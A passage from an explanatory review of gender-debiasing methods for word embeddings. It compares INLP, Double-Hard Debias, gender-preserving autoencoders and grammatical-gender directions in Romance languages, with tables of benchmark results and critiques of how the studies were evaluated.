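*Girlfriend* moves much further away than with the other methods, while *nurses* stays in first place. *Woman*, however, remains closer than after the 2016 procedure. Kumar and colleagues report that their method outperformed the others while disturbing other meaning only minimally. Part of that success follows from the design, because the method pushes away the same neighbours that their new measure counts, namely those whose similarity depends on the gender direction.

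Simple changes in how often words occur can alter the gender direction, so an estimate of gender may partly measure frequency. Double-Hard Debias, from Wang and colleagues, therefore removes a direction associated with frequency from the whole embedding before applying the 2016 projection. Wang and colleagues test several principal components and choose the one whose removal makes male-leaning and female-leaning words hardest to cluster. Because they select the direction this way, a low clustering score afterwards is weak evidence of success. They report that the vectors remain as good as before for analogies and for use in other programs.

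### The effect on other meanings

Most of these methods barely change how well the vectors match people's judgments of similarity. The table gives scores on SimLex-999, a benchmark of the same kind as the RG and WS lists in the 2016 results:

| Method and vectors | SimLex-999 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, GloVe | 0.373 | 0.489 |
| Mean projection, GloVe | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Linear removal by Vargas and Cotterell, GloVe | 0.302 | 0.298 |
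| The same, word2vec | 0.121 | 0.119 |
| *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, GloVe | 0.400 | 0.387 to 0.396 |

The word2vec score started so low that it had little room to fall. The large rise after INLP is surprising, and three other similarity scores also rose, by 0.044 to 0.104. Removing directions destroys information, so it isn't obvious why the vectors should improve. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that many words have a large gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity, but they didn't test this.

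Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that adding random projections after mean projection, or after the first few rounds of INLP, improved the SimLex score in the same way, so the gain has nothing specifically to do with gender. Random projections also reproduced INLP's larger reduction in WEAT scores. This undermines another apparent success of INLP, which left the three associations with first names no longer significant (p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761).

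A benchmark average can also hide damage to particular words. Ravfogel and colleagues list the neighbours of 40 random words, and most hardly change. *Lawyers*, for example, keeps *attorneys*, *lawyer* and *attorney*. First names fare differently:

| Word | Nearest neighbours before INLP | After |
|---|---|---|
| emma | emily, lucy, sarah | grint, frain, watson |
| robert | richard, william, james | pattinson, mccammon, blacksportsonline |
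| sophia | anna, lydia, julia | hagia, antipolis, topkapi |
| william | henry, edward, james | edward, henry, sir |

Ravfogel and colleagues describe this as a move from gendered names towards family names, which are neutral. But if INLP had removed only gender, *emma* should still be close to other first names, now including male ones. Instead, its nearest neighbours are surnames, including that of the actress Emma Watson, and the nearest neighbour of *sophia* is *hagia*, from Hagia Sophia in Istanbul. For these words, INLP seems to have removed much of the information that marks them as first names. The makeup of the neutral class may explain this. If the strongly gendered words of both sexes included many first names and the neutral words few, being a first name would help a classifier tell the neutral class from the other two, and INLP would remove that information.

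Predicting professions from the biographies gives a more practical measure of the loss. A linear classifier using the summed FastText vectors named the person's profession, out of 28, with 78.1% accuracy before INLP and 73.0% after. In the comparison by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, accuracy was 73.6% after INLP and 75.6% after mean projection, so fewer projections reduced accuracy less. Removing even a single direction should cause some loss, because men and women are unevenly distributed across professions.

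SPLINCE, a relative of LEACE, tries to prevent this loss by also requiring that the edited vectors keep the same covariance with a second label, such as profession (*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, 2026). This protects only the meanings that someone has labeled, so a list of professions would not have kept *emma* close to *emily*.

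## Can definitional gender be separated from stereotype and grammar?

Most erasure methods treat the gender of *queen* and the gender of *nurse* as the same thing. Only *queen* is female by definition, but a word's coordinate along the gender direction doesn't show this. In the Wikipedia vectors that Ethayarajh and colleagues measured, *nurse* had a more female coordinate than *queen*, so any cut-off that counted *queen* as female by definition would also count *nurse*.

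*She* and *her* occur near *queen* because queens are women and near *nurse* because most nurses are, and both patterns shift a word's vector in the same direction. Keeping one kind of gender while removing the other requires either an outside list of words or a second direction in the embedding.

### A classifier for gendered words

Bolukbasi and colleagues hand-checked a list of 218 gender-specific words from a vocabulary of 26,377. To extend the list to the full Google News embedding, which has three million entries, they trained a linear support vector machine to distinguish the 218 words from the rest of the smaller vocabulary, then ran it on all the other entries. The extended list had 6,449 words.

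The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 95.12% but an F-score of only 0.627. The two scores differ so much because gendered words are rare, at 0.8% of the small vocabulary. An invented classifier shows the effect:

| | Always answers "neutral" | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered words found, out of 218 | 0 | 199 |
| Neutral words wrongly flagged, out of 26,159 | 0 | 217 |
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 99.1% |
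| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 95.2% |
| F-score | 0 | 0.63 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two groups. The 217 false alarms barely affect it, since they are less than 1% of the neutral words. The F-score is twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flagged words plus the number of truly gendered words, or 398/634 here. It is low because more than half of the flags are wrong.

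The real counts may well be different, because Bolukbasi and colleagues tuned a setting for the balanced score and otherwise left it at its default. But if half of the 6,231 added words were wrongly added, about 3,000 neutral words would have kept their gender coordinates. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) point out in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* that the 2016 procedure never neutralises a stereotyped word if the classifier mistakes it for a gendered one.

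Some of the classifier's errors may be disagreements about the list. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention *beard* and *estrogen* as doubtful cases, since some women have beards and men have small amounts of estrogen. For words with several senses, they used the dictionary definition of the most frequent one. The classifier also has to give each word a single label, because the embedding represents all of a word's senses with one vector.

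### A second direction

The weights of a linear classifier form a direction, so this classifier provides a second axis alongside the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues plotted words on both axes. *King* and *queen* should be far apart on the gender axis but on the same side of the classifier's axis, with *captain* and *nurse* on the other side. The scores come from words the classifier had not seen in training, so it can't simply have memorised the list.

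The old feature notation can represent something like this. *Nurse* has no value for [±male] because its definition doesn't specify one. The second axis might indicate whether a word has a value for the feature, and the gender direction might indicate which value it has. A word's definitional gender would then depend on at least two coordinates.

However, the classifier may have learned to recognise topic rather than definitional gender. The dictionary search looked for definitions containing words like *sister*, *husband* and *daughter*, which favours words about families, so a classifier could find many of them by topic alone. *Cousin*, *parent* and *monarch* would make a better test because they are about families and royalty but have no definitional gender. The average scores don't show how the classifier handles such words.

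The second axis also can't separate the definitional and stereotypical parts of a single word's gender. Some of the female coordinate of *queen* may come from stereotypes about queens, but the 2016 procedure either neutralises a word or leaves its gender unchanged.

### Grandmother and grandfather

*Grandmother* and *grandfather* are both gendered by definition, but they also differ in ways that their definitions don't explain. In the Google News vectors, they are 0.38 apart along the gender direction g. Since this accounts for 27% of the squared distance between them, they must be about 0.62 apart in the directions perpendicular to g. Call that second part of the difference r. How much closer *babysit* is to *grandmother* than to *grandfather* then depends on two terms:

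babysit · (grandmother − grandfather) = 0.38 (babysit · g) + babysit · r

The first term is the effect of the shared gender direction g, so it would be the same for any other pair equally far apart along g. But Bolukbasi and colleagues note that *babysit* is more similar to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, and that this difference is larger than for other gendered pairs. The extra difference must come largely from r. Projecting g out of *babysit* removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

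Equalising *grandfather* and *grandmother* removes r completely, including the part that comes from the legal sense of *grandfather*. As a legal verb, *grandfather* means to exempt existing cases from a new rule, and *grandmother* has no equivalent sense.

If *grandfather* had a coordinate of 0.3 for law and *grandmother* had zero, averaging would give each of them 0.15, before any rescaling. *Grandmother* would acquire a legal sense, and *regulation* would be equally close to both words. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that equalising removes a useful distinction, since a program that predicts text should treat *grandfather* as a likelier verb than *grandmother* when the object is a regulation.

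One would have to split r to remove the childcare associations and keep the legal ones. Schmidt's approach to *bank* suggests projecting out *babysit* and similar words while leaving *regulation* alone. But someone would have to list the unwanted associations of every pair and decide which are stereotypes.

### Gender-preserving debiasing

Kaneko and Bollegala decided in advance how to treat gender in four groups of words. They took 223 feminine and 223 masculine words from the lists that Zhao and colleagues had made for GN-GloVe, 1,031 neutral words that two annotators had checked, and 166 stereotyped professions. They aimed to keep the gender of the feminine and masculine words and remove it from the professions.

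They wanted *beard* to stay close to male words and *bikini* to female ones, even though neither word is gendered by definition, because these associations are useful and don't discriminate against anyone. Their method therefore separates fair from unfair gender associations, which is slightly different from separating definition from stereotype.

The method uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The first, the encoder, turns each word vector into a new vector of the same size, and the second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original from it. The encoder's output is the edited embedding. Training reduces the sum

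L = 0.0001 (L_f + L_m + L_g) + L_r

L_f is the error of a small network that learns to score feminine words as 1 and all others as 0, and L_m is the equivalent error for masculine words. L_g pushes the vectors of neutral and stereotyped words towards a right angle with a gender direction, as J_E does in GN-GloVe. L_r is the error in rebuilding the original vectors.

Kaneko and Bollegala tested the method on the puzzles from Zhao and colleagues, in which a program picks the pair most like he–she from four candidates. They also ran an autoencoder without the three gender terms:

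| | Picks definitional pair, 440 puzzles | Picks stereotyped pair, 440 puzzles | Picks definitional pair, 40 puzzles with new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 57.5% |
| Autoencoder only | 82.7% | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| Gender-preserving | 84.3% | 8.0% | 65% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 1.4% | 75% |
| Autoencoder only | 98.0% | 1.6% | 77.5% |
| Gender-preserving | 98.4% | 1.1% | 82.5% |

The gender-preserving version does best in every column, but the autoencoder alone achieves much of the improvement. On GloVe, the autoencoder alone reduces stereotyped answers from 10.9% to 8.2%, and adding the gender terms reduces them only to 8.0%. In the last column, the gender terms add one correct answer out of 40 for GloVe and two for GN-GloVe. Kaneko and Bollegala tested whether the gender-preserving version differed significantly from GloVe and from the 2016 procedure, but not from the autoencoder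 alone.

Their charts of individual words look better. In the original GloVe vectors, gendered and stereotyped words have a similar spread of coordinates along he − she. After the edit, the stereotyped words are closer to zero and the gendered words have hardly moved. But the method is trained to produce this result, so the charts are weak evidence that it found a real boundary between definitional and stereotypical gender.

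The editing slightly degraded other meanings. Analogy accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.9% on the main benchmark and from 53.8% to 51.3% on the MSR analogies. Because the usual similarity benchmarks contain stereotypes themselves, Kaneko and Bollegala added an opposite-gender counterpart to each gendered pair and gave it the same rating, such as baby–father for baby–mother. On these balanced lists, the edited GloVe vectors scored slightly below the originals in five of six cases and equalled them in the other.

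Kaneko and Bollegala did not run a recovery test, but Wang and colleagues clustered the gender-preserving version of GN-GloVe. K-means still separated words that had leaned male before debiasing from those that had leaned female, with 100% accuracy for the top 100 and top 500 words and 99.4% for the top 1,000. When Wang and colleagues applied their own method, Double-Hard Debias, to GloVe, the clustering accuracy was between 51.5% and 59.5%.

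This result is unsurprising because the formula weights the term for rebuilding the original vectors 10,000 times as heavily as each gender term. If the decoder could rebuild *nurse* perfectly, running it on the edited vector would recover the old gender coordinate. An edit that allows perfect reconstruction can therefore move gender information elsewhere in the vector but can't remove it.

Newer language models, whose word vectors depend on the sentence, raise a similar problem. They should keep the gender that a pronoun reveals without encoding the stereotype that nurses are women. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, looked for both kinds of information in two such models, BERT and ELECTRA. They rotated the vectors to new axes, identified which axes predicted each kind, and found that some were useful for both.

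Limisiewicz and Mareček removed all the bias axes from the last layer of the smaller of their two BERT models. This cut a measure of stereotyping by 73%, but also cut the same measure for factually gendered words like *princess* by 53%. When they kept the axes that mattered more for factual gender, the reductions were 63% and 39%. Stereotypical and factual gender are therefore partly separable in this model, but protecting factual gender also preserves some of the stereotyping. They add that a classifier could still easily recover a person's factual gender, and that some of the bias remains.

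### Nouns for objects

In many languages, a noun can have a grammatical gender that is unrelated to its definition or to any stereotype. The word for flower is masculine in Italian (*fiore*) and feminine in German (*Blume*). Articles and adjectives change form to agree with the noun. In Italian, for example, "long" is *lungo* with the masculine *viaggio* (journey) and *lunga* with the feminine *gita* (trip). Nouns of the same gender therefore share many neighbouring words, whatever they mean.

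These shared neighbours affect the vectors. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, found that most of the ten nearest neighbours of *gita* (trip) are feminine and that *viaggio* (journey) isn't among them, whereas *journey* is one of the ten nearest neighbours of *trip* in English. Along the Italian he − she direction, *secolo* (century) has a coordinate of 0.073 and *zuppa* (soup) has −0.079. In English vectors also trained on Wikipedia, *manager* is at 0.06 and *nurse* at −0.10, so *zuppa* is nearly as far toward the female end in Italian as *nurse* is in English.

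*Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) likewise reports that grammatical gender affects word associations more than topical gender bias does.

Nouns for objects are a useful test of projection because their grammatical gender is mostly arbitrary. Gender is hard to distinguish from topic in English, but researchers can compare Italian nouns with their English translations, which have the same topics but no grammatical gender.

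Gonen and colleagues did this with 529 pairs of nouns for inanimate things. They compared the average cosine of pairs with the same gender and pairs with different genders, before and after two attempts to remove the effect:

| | Same gender | Different gender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, original | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| Italian, gender direction projected out | 0.439 | 0.390 | 0.049 |
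| Italian, retrained on altered text | 0.434 | 0.421 | 0.013 |
| English translations | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |

The English gap of 0.009 can't come from grammar, so grammar accounts for about 0.048 of the Italian gap. Projecting out the gender direction, which came from Italian versions of the ten English pairs, removed only 17% of that. Every noun in the test then had a gender coordinate of zero, yet nouns of the same gender were still noticeably closer to each other than to nouns of the other gender.

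For the third row, Gonen and colleagues changed the neighbouring words to their feminine forms during training but left the nouns unchanged. This removed 92% of the excess gap. In German, replacing neighbouring words with their dictionary forms removed all of it. The excess gap therefore came from grammatical agreement in the text, which is a clearer causal result than anyone has obtained for English stereotypes. The vectors also matched human similarity ratings slightly better afterwards, so removing this kind of gender did no obvious harm to other meanings.

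The change to the text had to be very thorough. The Italian article *delle* (of the, feminine plural) has two masculine forms, the common *dei* and the rarer *degli*. If a program always replaces *delle* with *degli*, then *degli* becomes a sign of feminine nouns. A simple conversion to masculine forms removed only 35% of the excess in Italian and 12% in German. Small traces of gender left in this way could also have weakened the effect of swapping gendered words in English text.

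### Separate directions for grammar and sex

Gonen and colleagues conclude that gender is deeply embedded in the vectors. But they projected out a direction based on words for people, and the grammatical gender of objects may have a different direction. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (Zhou, Shi et al., 2019) estimated both directions in Spanish and French embeddings.

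They found the semantic direction in the usual way, from pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre* (woman and man). Nouns for objects don't come in such pairs. For example, *agua* (water) has no masculine partner. They therefore found the grammatical direction by applying linear discriminant analysis to about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. This method finds the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each. The resulting direction predicted the gender of new nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

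The two directions had a cosine of 0.389, an angle of 67 degrees. This may explain why the projection did so little in Italian. Suppose the average masculine and feminine nouns differ by a vector m, which has a cosine of c with the removed direction. The similarity gap between same-gender and different-gender pairs is proportional to the squared length of m, so the projection reduces the gap by a fraction c². With c = 0.389, the reduction is 15%, close to the 17% in Italian. The match could be a coincidence, because the languages and embeddings differ and a direction from discriminant analysis isn't exactly m. But the calculation shows that the projection could fail this badly even if grammatical gender had only one direction.

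Zhou and colleagues then made the semantic direction perpendicular to the grammatical one by projecting out the overlap:

semantic direction = d − (d · h) h

Here d is the direction from the pairs and h is the grammatical direction. Subtracting d's projection onto h assigns their whole overlap to grammar. As with gender and care work in *nurse*, we can't tell from the vectors whether that is right. *Mujer* is grammatically feminine and also means a woman, so the pairs that define d differ in both grammatical gender and meaning.

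In a chart of selected Spanish words, the words for objects such as maps and spoons lie near zero on the new semantic axis but on either side of zero on the grammatical axis. The masculine and feminine forms of occupation words lie on opposite sides of zero on both axes, but on the semantic axis the feminine forms are further from zero. This may be because Spanish also uses masculine forms for mixed groups and for people in general, which would bring their contexts closer to neutral.

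A translation test shows a similar imbalance. Zhou and colleagues combined, for example, the English *doctor* with the Spanish *buena*, the feminine form of "good", and checked how high *doctora* ranked among the nearest Spanish words. They scored each correct answer as one divided by its rank. Scores averaged 0.69 for masculine forms and 0.21 for feminine ones. The feminine score rose to 0.35 when they moved the occupations to more symmetrical positions in embeddings aligned with edited English vectors. An adjective's gender therefore combines poorly with a noun's meaning, at least for feminine forms.

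Zhou and colleagues did not run the recovery tests that Gonen and Goldberg used in English. They point out that masculine and feminine words in Spanish would form separate clusters because of grammar, even if no stereotypes remained. A test could avoid this problem by comparing only nouns of the same grammatical gender, some used more in women's contexts and some more in men's.

### Grammatical gender in 2026

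In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) studied the same separation in newer language models for Spanish and French. For each language, they placed about 6,000 nouns for objects in simple template sentences and in sentences from Wikipedia. They then estimated the grammatical gender direction in three ways and projected it out.

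A good direction should remove the difference between masculine and feminine objects without removing the difference between *actor* and *actriz* (actress). These are the averages over all models and settings:

| | Gap between objects removed | Gap between occupations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between group averages | 93% | 82% |
| Linear support vector machine | 77% | 80% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 44% | 87% |

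Subtracting one group's average from the other's worked best overall, while the method Zhou and colleagues had used left more than half of the gap between objects. Xiao and Li infer that grammatical gender is a shift between two groups of words, and that the classifiers are too sensitive to noise.

But projecting out the difference between group averages, called mean projection, necessarily makes the averages equal, so the 93% partly follows from the method itself. The score falls short of 100% mainly because Xiao and Li tested on nouns they had not used to find the direction.

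The second column is more informative because the method doesn't guarantee its result. Most of the difference between male and female occupations remains after the grammatical direction is removed, which supports the idea that the two kinds of gender are largely separate. But the ideal score is unclear, because *actor* and *actriz* also differ in grammatical gender.

Xiao and Li conclude that template sentences give the cleanest direction. Using template sentences removed slightly more of the gap between objects than using Wikipedia sentences in all six combinations of language and model. But Wikipedia sentences scored higher in three of the six on the combined measure, which also rewards keeping the gap between occupations.

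The templates also contain articles and other words that agree with the noun where the grammar requires it. The models can infer a noun's gender from the article beside it, so the direction may partly reflect the surrounding words rather than the noun. A fixed word vector doesn't change with the sentence, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of the three estimates on fixed vectors. Xiao and Li also didn't train a new classifier on the projected vectors to see whether it could still tell masculine nouns from feminine ones.
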